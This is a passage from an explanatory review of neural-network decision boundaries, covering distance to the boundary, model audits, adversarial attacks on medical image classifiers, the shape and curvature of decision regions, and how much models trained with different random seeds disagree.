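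Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used MNIST, a much larger set of images, which shows handwritten digits. They trained two networks, each on half of the 60,000 training images. More than 73% of the mistakes were predictions with a probability of 80% or higher, and almost all of them were close to a boundary. For the mistakes close to a boundary, the correct class was always the nearest alternative or tied for nearest. For example, one network classified an 8 as a 3 with 98% probability, but the image was only 0.16 from the boundary with "8", while the next nearest boundary, with "5", was 0.56 away.

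Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same pattern using DeepFool on different networks. They measured distances for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images throughout training, mainly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Wrongly classified images were much closer to the boundary on average. They attribute this to training, which penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards the images on the wrong side of it.

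Mickisch and colleagues also found that the boundary moved closer to images in general. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data, then declined even as accuracy improved. The decline contradicts the intuition that training pushes the boundary away from the data in every direction. The average distance was about the same for training and test images. It declined much less under adversarial training, in which they replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial examples. On MNIST, adversarial training roughly doubled the average distance.

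All of these distances are upper bounds, so part of the decline could be due to DeepFool becoming better at finding the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the distances with other methods and describe their paper as work in progress. They suggest that distance could help detect misclassified images, but did not build and test a detector.

These results make distance a plausible warning sign for inputs that resemble the training data, but distance is not a probability of error. A distance of 0.022 is meaningful only for that network and that scaling of the 30 measurements, and a hospital would have to record the classifier's errors on its own patients to choose a warning threshold.

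### Auditing a model with closest boundary points

The change needed to reach the boundary can also reveal a model's faults. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) examined models of credit risk, credit-card default and income. For each person, they found the closest boundary point, then repeated the search with only chosen inputs allowed to change. If only one continuous input can change, bisection is enough.

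One model predicted that a 24-year-old woman with a current bill of $3,913 would default on her credit card. With everything else unchanged, her bill would have to fall to −$2,310,000 to reverse the prediction, meaning that the bank owed her that amount. Someone with no bill cannot default on it, but the training data contained no such examples. The model's test accuracy of 81.8%, slightly higher than that of an earlier linear model, did not reveal the problem.

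Another audit found an effect of race that barely showed in the predicted probabilities. An income model predicted, with a probability of 0.9989, that a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade earned at most $50,000. Changing his race altered that probability by no more than 0.0007. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then kept his education fixed and searched for the closest boundary point. To reach it, his age had to rise to 41.9 if he was Black but only to 32.4 if he was Asian, along with similar changes in marriage, job and working hours. When education could also change, the difference nearly disappeared.

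That comparison is informative because it applies the same measure of distance to two versions of one person. A single closest boundary point is harder to interpret. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's 2019 study of the same income data, the closest boundary point for one white person had a different race, and they questioned the model's use of race. But they had scaled the data so that one year of age counted as 1 unit and a change in any category counted as about 1.4. Changing the person's race therefore counted the same as changing their age by about 17 months, and with a different scale, the closest point might have had the same race. They describe their scaling as illustrative.

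The breast cancer results may have a similar problem. The measurements that did most to change a diagnosis from benign to malignant were the standard errors of the radius and the texture, which describe how much cells in the same sample vary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary divided each standard error by its mean, which usually gives a small number, and scaled the other measurements to between 0 and 1. A search for the smallest numerical change will favour inputs with a small range.

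An auditor can collect the changes that lead to the boundary for a group of people and look for patterns. Among people in the income data who were born in Mexico, reaching the closest boundary point meant changing sex to male for 40% of the women, but to female for less than 1% of the men. Being male evidently moved the model's prediction towards a high income.

Closest boundary points can help repair a model. In the credit-card data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary deliberately created an age bias by removing 70% of the younger people from the training set. Age became the third most influential input. They then took boundary points that differed from the original person in age, gave each one that person's correct label, and added them to the training set. After retraining, age fell to 11th, and accuracy rose slightly, from 80.83% to 80.9%.

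Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest a similar audit for a model that predicts cancer. The audit would suit laboratory values, because a point such as (3.52, 3.64) describes another plausible patient. With medical images, the closest boundary point usually looks identical to the original image.

### Invisible changes to medical images

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested how easily such changes fool medical classifiers. They used chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, photographs of melanomas and other skin lesions, and cross-sectional scans of the retina in four classes. On each dataset they trained a five-layer network and four residual networks of 8 to 50 layers, ten times each with different splits of the data. Without any attack, every network's average accuracy was between 95% and 97.5%.

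The stronger of their two attacks, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps towards a wrong class while keeping every pixel within a limit, ε, of its original value. The paper does not give the unit of ε, but the settings only make sense if it is one grey level out of 255. These were the average accuracies under attack:

| Images | Limit ε | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-50 |
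|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 0.8% |
| Skin lesions | 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scans | 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 36.1% |

For the 50-layer network, then, changing each pixel of a chest X-ray by at most one grey level, which no radiologist would notice, was enough to reverse nearly every correct diagnosis. The accuracies also give information about the distance to the boundary, since a successful attack means the boundary is within ε of the image. If the attack fails, the boundary may be farther away, or the attack may have missed it.

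Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler medical classifiers are more robust, and recommend the least complex model that is accurate enough. The five-layer network was clearly more robust than the others, though the table overstates the typical gap because the researchers chose the values of ε at which the gap was largest. It is less certain that complexity explains the difference. Among the residual networks, robustness did not consistently fall with depth, and on skin lesions the 20-layer network was less robust than the 50-layer one. The five-layer network also has a different design, and although it is shallow, its wide filters contain about 8.5 million weights.

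To explain the result, Rodriguez and colleagues drew maps on which images appeared closer to the boundary in the 50-layer network. The maps are weak evidence because they show features from the last hidden layer, while the attacks measured distance in the images themselves. The maps also reduce those features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which does not preserve distances, and the boundary they show comes from a separate classifier fitted to the two-dimensional points.

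A later benchmark of skin-image classifiers, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, also provides evidence against choosing a model by size. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, two compact architectures designed for efficiency, were exceptionally hard to defend, and hybrid designs outperformed such models by more than 25% under attack.

Medical images may be especially vulnerable because they are so alike. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a paper on malaria microscopy, reviews research that attributes this vulnerability to standardised images, similar backgrounds and a shortage of labelled data. This fits Konz and Mazurowski's finding that healthy and diseased scans can be very close together.

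Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images but sometimes lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. In Rodriguez and colleagues' study, the 8-layer network classified 82% of chest X-rays correctly at ε = 10 after this training, while its accuracy on unaltered X-rays fell from 97% to 94%. The 32-layer network's accuracy on unaltered retinal scans fell from 95% to 63%. The 50-layer network became the most robust of the four on retinal scans, another exception to the rule that simpler networks are more robust.

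This drawback may be avoidable. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss in the ability to rank chest X-rays correctly when the network has a large training set and normalises real and adversarial images separately. The robust models also worked well on 22,433 X-rays from another institution.

### Why an invisible change does not reveal the clinical sign

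An invisible change that reverses a diagnosis proves that the classifier is fragile. The patient has not changed, and a radiologist would give both images the same reading, so at least one of the classifier's two answers must be wrong. However, the altered image usually doesn't show which features the classifier relied on.

Suppose a linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 102,400 pixels by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. Changing every pixel by one grey level, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 102. Changing the 1,000 pixels of a visible shadow by 50 grey levels each lowers it by at most 50. The one-level change is invisible but has about twice the effect, because it adds up tiny contributions from the whole image, including areas with no medical meaning. A map of the changed pixels would look like noise.

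One classifier might rely on a shadow in the lung, and another on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. An invisible change to the image could change both classifiers' predictions without removing the shadow or the marker. To find out which one a classifier relies on, a researcher has to change the shadow and the marker separately, or generate a counterfactual image in which the difference is visible and realistic.

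The distance to the closest boundary point is a good measure of an image classifier's fragility, but the point itself is usually a poor explanation of the prediction. Restricting the search to realistic images improves the explanation. It also increases the distance, because it excludes closer, unrealistic images.

### Unstable, ambiguous and out-of-distribution cases

Distance to the boundary identifies only one kind of doubtful case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for explaining classifiers of tissue slides, distinguishes three kinds and recommends a different check for each.

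A case is unstable if it lies so close to the boundary that a small change in the input reverses the prediction. The appropriate check is to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. A case is ambiguous if the model has not learned a consistent rule for the part of the input space around it. For these cases, Innani and colleagues recommend retrieving the most similar training cases and checking whether their labels agree. A case is out-of-distribution if no training example resembles it. They recommend detecting such cases with a trust score based on distances to labelled examples in the network's feature space.

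One patient can have more than one of these problems. The prediction for the patient at (4, 4) is unstable if measurement error is around 0.6 units. If only 55 in 100 such patients have the disease, the labels of similar patients disagree as well. Repeating the blood test may solve the first problem by showing which side of the line the patient's true values fall on, but the second requires a different test.

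Only a comparison with the training data would reveal that the patient at (0, 40) is out of distribution, because neither distance nor probability indicates it. For tissue slides, Innani and colleagues advise setting the similarity cut-off separately for each institution and scanner, because changing the scanner can affect how similar two slides appear to the network.

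## Measuring the shape of boundaries and regions around real images

A change too small to see can alter a classifier's prediction for almost any image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One of their networks, trained on handwritten digits, misclassified all its training images after changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise five times as large caused errors only 5% of the time.

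It is puzzling that random noise rarely pushes an image into the wrong class when other classes are so close to every image. That closeness might mean that decision regions are shattered into many fragments. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified points form tiny "pockets", scattered like rational numbers among the real numbers. There are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number, but a real number chosen at random is almost never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

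Alternatively, each class could have one large connected region whose boundary passes close to almost every image. The theorems that guarantee connected regions don't apply to most image classifiers because their layers are too wide. Researchers have therefore tested trained networks directly.

### Paths within a decision region

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took pairs of images that CaffeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs, put in the same class. For each pair, they looked for a path between the images that stayed in that class.

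Their program starts with the straight line between the images and checks the predicted class at points along it. If any point has the wrong class, the program takes the midpoint of the line and, if necessary, moves it to the nearest point with the right class. This produces two shorter lines, and the program repeats the procedure on each until every point it checks has the right class.

The program was tested on 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were real photographs. In the second, one was a photograph of something else, altered slightly so that CaffeNet put it in the same class as the other image. In the third, one was random static, altered for the same purpose. The program found a path for every pair.

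The altered photographs are the most informative because they are adversarial examples. If they sat in isolated pockets, no path could connect them to a real image of the class without leaving the class. The program checked only a sample of points on each path, so it could have missed a very thin strip of another class, but its success in all 1,000 cases is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

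Most of the paths between real photographs were straight or nearly straight. About 80% of random blends of two images from the same class stayed in that class, but blends of five or more usually did not. The regions are therefore connected but not convex (a convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). Similarly, in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network, straight lines within the "ship" region connected even the most isolated ship to 220 others, and paths made of several such lines connected every pair of ships.

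A path that keeps the classifier's confidence high has to bend more between a real image and an adversarial example than between two real images. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 5,000 pairs of real photographs with 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial example. They followed the straight line between the images in each pair and recorded how far the classifier's confidence in their shared class fell. Confidence typically fell to about 63% of its value at the less confident end for real pairs, and to about 0.5% for adversarial pairs. Bending the line around the low-confidence areas restored the confidence. One bend was enough for two real images, but the adversarial example they examined in detail needed several.

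In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) studied how far a decision region extends. Their program moves in small steps from a source image towards a target image of another class. At each step, it removes the part of the movement that would change the classifier's confidence, then adds a small correction to keep the confidence high. Starting from a goose, with a Scottish terrier as the target, it produced an image that looks like the terrier but that the classifier still confidently labelled a goose.

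They repeated this for about 1,000 photographs with five targets each. For a normally trained 50-layer network, the final images differed from their targets by only about two grey levels out of 255. The network's average confidence in the original class was 96% along the straight line from the source to the final image. The "goose" region evidently has long arms that reach near-copies of dogs, and probably of most other things. A connected region is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned what a goose looks like.

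Connectedness may not depend on training. Vrabel and colleagues also found connecting paths in an untrained network, and they conjecture that the paths result from high dimension. Their proof sketch uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly open cells form a continuous route. Each cell has more neighbours in a higher dimension, so a route can form with a smaller share of cells open.

### Testing for holes

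A connected region can still have a hole. In the three-unit network described earlier, the positive region is connected but surrounds a negative hexagon, so a loop around the hexagon cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. A connected region is *simply connected* if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, each loop has a surface that fills it and stays inside the region.

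Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tried to build such surfaces. For each loop, they took four images that a network put in the same class and joined them using Fawzi and colleagues' method. Their program then proceeds as follows:

1. It stretches a surface across the loop, made of blends of the four images, and checks the predicted class on a grid of points.
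2. If a point has the wrong class, the program cuts that patch of the surface into four. It moves any new corners with the wrong class back into the region.
3. It accepts a patch when every grid point has the right class, or when the four corners do and differ by at most half a grey level, averaged over the image.
4. If some patches still fail after 14 rounds of cutting, the loop counts as unresolved.

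The program filled all 6,000 loops in the main experiment, which used one loop for each of 1,000 classes of photographs in each of six trained networks, including two transformers. The share of loops that needed no cutting ranged from 6.5% to 41.5% depending on the network. No loop needed more than 10 rounds.

To check that the program would not fill every loop it was given, Swaminathan and Akgün tested it on an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a ring in two dimensions and extended without limit in the other 3,070. The program could not fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed the hole and accepted the loop when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less.

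They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An untrained network puts nearly every image in the same class, so they subtracted each class's average score to spread out the predictions. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted untrained ones. A longer search might have filled the other 643, so those regions don't necessarily have holes. The adjustment also changes the regions, so training may not explain the whole difference.

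Because the resolution is finite, the program could miss a hole smaller than the final patches, or a small patch of another class on the surface itself. Swaminathan and Akgün checked 8,450 points on two finished surfaces and found six with the wrong class, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small. At other resolutions, the program failed to repair between 2% and 3% of the surfaces. They also used only one loop per class from each network, so there could be larger holes elsewhere.

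Some holes would not block a loop at any resolution. In three dimensions, a loop can slide off a ball-shaped hole, so only a hole that runs through the region, like a tunnel, can trap it. If the "goose" region completely enclosed a pocket of "dog", every loop of goose images could still shrink to a point. Filled loops are therefore not evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' pockets. The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found between adversarial examples and real images are much better evidence on whether those pockets exist.

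### Curvature

Curvature measures how sharply a boundary bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a straight line has curvature zero. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) applies the same idea to decision boundaries by finding the largest ball that fits inside a region and touches the boundary at a given point. The curvature at that point is one divided by the ball's radius.

A surface can bend in one direction and be flat in another, as a cylinder does, so a more detailed measure has to specify a direction. Let z be a point on the boundary between classes i and j, and let F = f_i − f_j be the difference between their scores. For a direction v along the boundary, the curvature is

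κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖).

Here ∇F(z) is the gradient of F, and H is a table of second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes from point to point.

Suppose a classifier calls a patient normal when a² + b² is below 25, where a and b are two laboratory values measured as deviations from the average. Then F = 25 − a² − b², and the boundary is a circle of radius 5. The gradient has length 10 everywhere on that circle, and vᵀHv is −2 for any v of length 1, so the curvature is −2/10 = −1/5. Subtracting the scores in the opposite order flips the sign of F and makes the curvature 1/5.

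With n inputs, the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point. The first is the largest curvature in any direction along the boundary, the second is the largest in any direction at right angles to that one, and so on. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so these curvatures are all zero inside each piece and undefined at the edges between pieces. To get a useful measurement, researchers either compare gradients a short distance apart or replace the ReLUs with smooth units.

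For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point closest to each of 1,000 images. The large majority of these curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary near a typical image was flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) had shown that the boundary of a deep network with random weights can become exponentially more curved as layers are added. The two results are compatible because that growth concerns only the most curved directions.

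Fawzi and colleagues also found more negative than positive curvatures near real images. It is unclear which way the boundary bends, though, because their text gives a negative average near real images, while their table lists a positive average for 94% to 97% of the same kind of points. The order of subtraction could explain this difference in sign.

Paiton and colleagues found a different problem with earlier formulas for principal curvature, including the one Fawzi and colleagues used. They tested several on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius. One formula, from later work by Moosavi-Dezfooli, was wrong by factors of thousands on large spheres. As printed, it omits a step that divides the gradient by its length. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers may have computed the right values in their own experiments.

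The formula from *Exponential expressivity* had a much smaller error. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, its average error was 0.1, which is exactly what nine correct curvatures and one extra zero would give. In 3,072 dimensions, one extra zero would hardly matter. The corrected method gives the right number of curvatures because it describes the boundary near each point as the graph of a function with n − 1 inputs. Its results matched the spheres' curvatures to within rounding error.

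### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

The closest boundary point gives only one direction in which an image is vulnerable. To find more, Paiton and colleagues searched for the closest boundary point in any direction at right angles to the first direction, then at right angles to both, and so on. They stopped after 50 directions for each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions.

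The table shows how many of the 100 images changed class within a given distance. The counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for a 50-layer network. A change of length 0.25 amounts to about one grey level per pixel.

| Length of change | Normal training, closest direction | Normal training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, closest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
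|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

After normal training, a change of about one grey level per pixel was enough to alter most predictions, even in the tenth direction. The required distance grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, where the changes were still too small to notice by eye.

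In a linear classifier with ten classes, an image has at most nine flat boundaries around it, one for each other class. The search would find at most nine directions, because every remaining direction would run parallel to all of these boundaries. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, so the boundary must bend around the images to some extent. This fits with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that the boundary is curved in a few directions and flat in thousands of others.

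Paiton and colleagues looked between the 50 directions by choosing 100 random mixtures of them for each image and using bisection to find the boundary along each mixture. The distances usually changed smoothly, although in some places the boundary was much farther away. They counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range, which excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the normally trained network. The excluded points probably tend to be farther away, so the reported averages may underestimate the distance to the boundary.

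Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results refute two earlier explanations of adversarial examples. One is Szegedy and colleagues' isolated pockets. The other is sharp spikes of other classes, which Paiton and colleagues attribute to *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019). The evidence against isolated pockets and narrow spikes is good, since neither would produce a boundary that stays close across 50 dimensions and changes smoothly between them.

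However, the older account is still right that only a small share of directions lead to a nearby boundary, as Yu and colleagues stressed, since 50 dimensions are few out of 3,072. Tests with random changes confirm this. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random changes five times as large as the smallest successful attack typically affected fewer than 5% of images, even with 2,000 attempts per image.

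### What adversarial training changes

Besides moving the boundary away from images, adversarial training makes it flatter. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, continued training an 18-layer network on adversarial examples, and found that both the boundary and the loss became much less curved around images. (The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the right answer.)

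Flattening the loss can itself increase the distance to the boundary. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 before the prediction changes, and initially rises by 1 per unit of distance. The boundary is 1 unit away if the loss keeps rising at that rate, but only half a unit away if the loss curves upwards with a second derivative of 4.

To test whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. They then attacked an 18-layer network, changing each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. Its accuracy under attack was 0% after normal training, 36.3% with the curvature penalty and 43.7% after adversarial training. Reducing curvature therefore provides much of the robustness gained from adversarial training. Both methods also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.9%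 to 81.2% with the penalty and to 79.4% with adversarial training.

A flatter boundary is also easier to find. Before the extra training on adversarial examples, the network was 38% accurate under a one-step attack limited to 4 grey levels and 0.2% accurate under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, the figures were 61% and 56.9%. This suggests that linear approximations, which can give badly wrong distances in ordinary networks, are more reliable after adversarial training.

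Paiton and colleagues confirmed the flattening with their own curvature measure. The effect was stronger in the directions where the boundary is closest than in random directions. They compared two architectures and found that the type of training, normal or adversarial, affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class across the boundary in each of the 50 directions and calculated the entropy, which is higher when the classes are more varied and evenly mixed. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in the 50-layer network (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) but for only six in the larger network, so the effect is not very consistent. Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even mix as a sign that the nearest classes are less closely related in meaning to the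 image. Yet the changes needed to cross the boundary became more meaningful. For example, some ship images that the adversarially trained network classified as cars had acquired shapes like wheels.

Moving the boundary away from images can make the classifier too insensitive to changes that should matter. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured a network's confidence throughout triangles whose corners were a source image and two images that looked like other classes. In a 50-layer network, average confidence in the source's class was 56% after normal training and 83% after adversarial training, even though the adversarially trained network was less confident about the source images. In a small transformer, adversarial training lowered the average from 68% to 59%, so this side effect may depend on the architecture.

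### How a connected region can have a boundary close to every image

A large region can have a boundary close to almost all of its points without having holes or being fragmented, so closeness to a boundary is not a sign of fragmentation. For example, shrinking the radius of a solid ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99 to the power of 3,072, which is less than one trillionth. Nearly all of the ball's volume is therefore within 1% of the radius from its surface, even though the ball is convex. Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so this example doesn't prove that they lie near a boundary.

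High dimension also explains why random noise is so harmless, without any need for pockets. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and 0.1 units away. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, so only about 1/55 of any movement is towards or away from the boundary. Noise would typically have to be about 5.5 units long to cross it, and half of all random directions would never cross it.

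The same reasoning helps explain why straight lines between images usually stay in one region. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary curves in similar directions around different images, and identified 200 of these shared directions. Networks were much more sensitive to noise in these directions than in others. The component of a typical adversarial change along these directions had 60% to 64% of the change's total length, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two real images. Moving from one photograph to another therefore changes the image a lot, but mostly in directions that have little effect on the prediction.

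All of these measurements come from everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of house numbers. There seems to be no comparable study of a medical classifier, although one may exist in the clinical literature. Rodriguez and colleagues' attacks showed that the boundary is close to medical images too. It is less certain that the regions are connected in the same way, because the gap between healthy and diseased scans can be very narrow.

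Balasubramanian and colleagues' walk from one class towards another might be the most useful experiment to repeat on patients' images. If a program can gradually turn a healthy scan into a near-copy of a diseased one while the classifier still labels it healthy, the classifier could miss disease that a radiologist would see. Researchers would then have to find out whether any real scans fall in the same part of the region the classifier labels healthy.

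## Drawing decision regions in two dimensions

A picture can show several decision regions and their boundaries at once, but a page has two dimensions and a 320 × 320 X-ray has 102,400. Researchers therefore either draw the plane that passes through three real inputs or arrange a whole dataset on the page and colour in the space between the points.

### A plane through three inputs

Take three patients with three laboratory values each, recorded as deviations from normal:

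x1 = (0, 0, 0), x2 = (4, 0, 0), x3 = (1, 3, 4).

The first axis of the plane runs from the first patient to the second, so v1 = x2 − x1 = (4, 0, 0). The step from the first patient to the third, v2 = (1, 3, 4), points partly along that axis. Subtracting the shared part gives a second axis at right angles to the first:

w = v2 − (v2·v1 / v1·v1) v1 = (0, 3, 4).

This axis is 5 units long, so the patients appear on the page at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 5). The second and third patients are √34 apart both on the page and in the original three dimensions. The same is true of any two points on the plane if both axes have the same scale.

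A program then lays a grid over the plane, works out the input at each grid point, runs the classifier on it and colours the point by predicted class. Inside the triangle, every input is a weighted average of the three patients. The steps are the same for images. A grid is less exact than SplineCam, but it requires only the classifier's predictions, so it works for any architecture.

### Planes far from real images

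In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted decision regions on planes through three images, using several kinds of network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the three images were random static or photographs with shuffled pixels, the planes had almost no boundaries. One network classified all the static as "bird", and another classified it as "frog" or "automobile".

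They also proved a lemma that helps explain this. Suppose a network turns an image of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, into a score f between 0 and 1, and that for any two images x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖.

The constant L limits how fast the score can change. If every pixel value changes by 0.01, the score changes by at most 0.01L. Let m be the median score over all possible images. Then the score of an image of random pixels is within t of m with a probability of at least

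1 − L e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

The proof starts from the fact that at least half of all possible images score m or less. In a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is close to any set that fills half the cube, so almost every image is close to one that scores m or less. Since the score changes slowly, almost no image can score much above m. The same argument, applied to the images that score m or more, shows that almost no image scores much below m.

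For a 320 × 320 X-ray and L = 10, the chance that a random image scores more than 0.1 from the median is below 10^−28. But L may be much larger in practice. If changing every pixel by one grey level can move the score from 0 to 1, L is at least 255, and the lemma gives no useful bound at t = 0.1. Rodriguez and colleagues' attacks reversed diagnoses with changes that small, so for ordinary medical classifiers the blank planes are better evidence than the lemma.

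A plane in a random part of input space shows little about how a classifier treats real inputs. Somepalli and colleagues therefore drew their other planes through real photographs.

### Training the same network twice

A number called the random seed usually determines a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training images, so two training runs with different seeds produce different networks. To measure how much such networks differ, Somepalli and colleagues defined a reproducibility score, the share of points on a plane that two networks put in the same class. They averaged it over 500 planes with 2,500 points each.

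The table gives the scores for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, a standard method. It also shows how often separate runs agreed on test photographs, and on the same photographs after random changes such as cropping, rotation or blurring. Both of these comparisons come from the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*

| Network | Agreement on test photographs | Agreement on altered photographs | Agreement on planes |
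|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Each ResNet-18 was about 95% accurate. Two of them agreed on 96% of the test photographs but disagreed on about 16% of the points on the planes. A standard test can make two runs look more alike than they are because it checks them only at the test images.

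Agreement was as low on the altered photographs, which still show single objects, as on the points on a plane, which are blends that look like double exposures and that a classifier may never be given in practice. A hospital that changes how it crops or processes its scans might also find that two versions of a model differ more than their test results suggested.

Wider convolutional networks were more reproducible, and differences between architectures were larger than differences between runs. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer draw very different boundaries but make similar predictions on test data. The claim about similar predictions is doubtful, because ResNet-18 was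 95.3% accurate and the vision transformer 75.5%, so they must have disagreed on at least 19.8% of the test photographs.

The training method also affects the score. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without doing much harm, raised ResNet-18's score from 83.7% to 87.2%. It barely changed the vision transformer's score and slightly lowered its accuracy. A high score does not mean that the boundary is in the right place, since two networks that gave every image the same label would agree perfectly.

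### Wrong labels and fragmented regions

Somepalli and colleagues also studied what happens when some training labels are wrong. They trained versions of ResNet-18 whose width, set by the number of filters in each layer, ranged from 1 to the standard 64. They trained one set on correct labels and another with random wrong labels on 20% of the training images.

With the wrong labels, test error fell until the width reached 4, rose to a peak at about 10, then fell again. This pattern is known as double descent. The peak comes near the width at which a network is just able to fit the training labels, including the wrong ones. (At a width of 10, the networks had fitted most of the correct labels but still not all of the wrong ones.)

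At that width, the planes broke up into many small regions, and networks with different seeds produced different fragments. By a width of 20, the boundaries were much smoother. To check this on more than a few pictures, Somepalli and colleagues counted the connected regions on 1,000 planes for each network. The count peaked sharply near a width of 10, where the reproducibility score also dropped. A slice can make one region look like several, so the count measures how irregular the boundary is in slices, not how many regions there are in input space.

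Wider networks might make fewer errors because the wrongly classified patches around mislabelled images shrink, or because the unnecessary fragments disappear. To find out which, Somepalli and colleagues measured how far each image was from the boundary in random directions. As width increased beyond 10, this distance grew, even for mislabelled images. The patches around the wrong labels therefore grew while test error fell, which suggests that the fragments were the main cause of the peak in test error.

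This also means that a smooth and reproducible boundary can be wrong in the same places as its training labels. In one example, a mislabelled car lay close to the boundary at a width of 10, but in the middle of its own incorrect region at a width of 64. Medical labels contain errors too, as disagreements between clinicians suggest, but those errors are unlikely to be random. If doctors tend to miss the same kind of subtle pneumonia, the wrong labels will cluster, and the experiment did not test clustered errors.

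### Medical classifiers trained with different seeds

Before updating its software, a hospital would want to know how many patients' results depend on the random seed, which can't be determined from average performance. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the final training of four chest X-ray models with three new seeds and measured the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Its standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.001 for two of the models and 0.014 for the least stable. For classifiers of retinal photographs, *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.002 to 0.007 over three seeds.

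These results are reassuring about the averages, but two classifiers that are each 91% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 18% of patients, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The share of cases on which two models disagree is called churn.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) looked at individual cases. They used five kinds of medical images (abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and X-rays) and four architectures. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 networks were significantly less accurate than the best network for the same combination.

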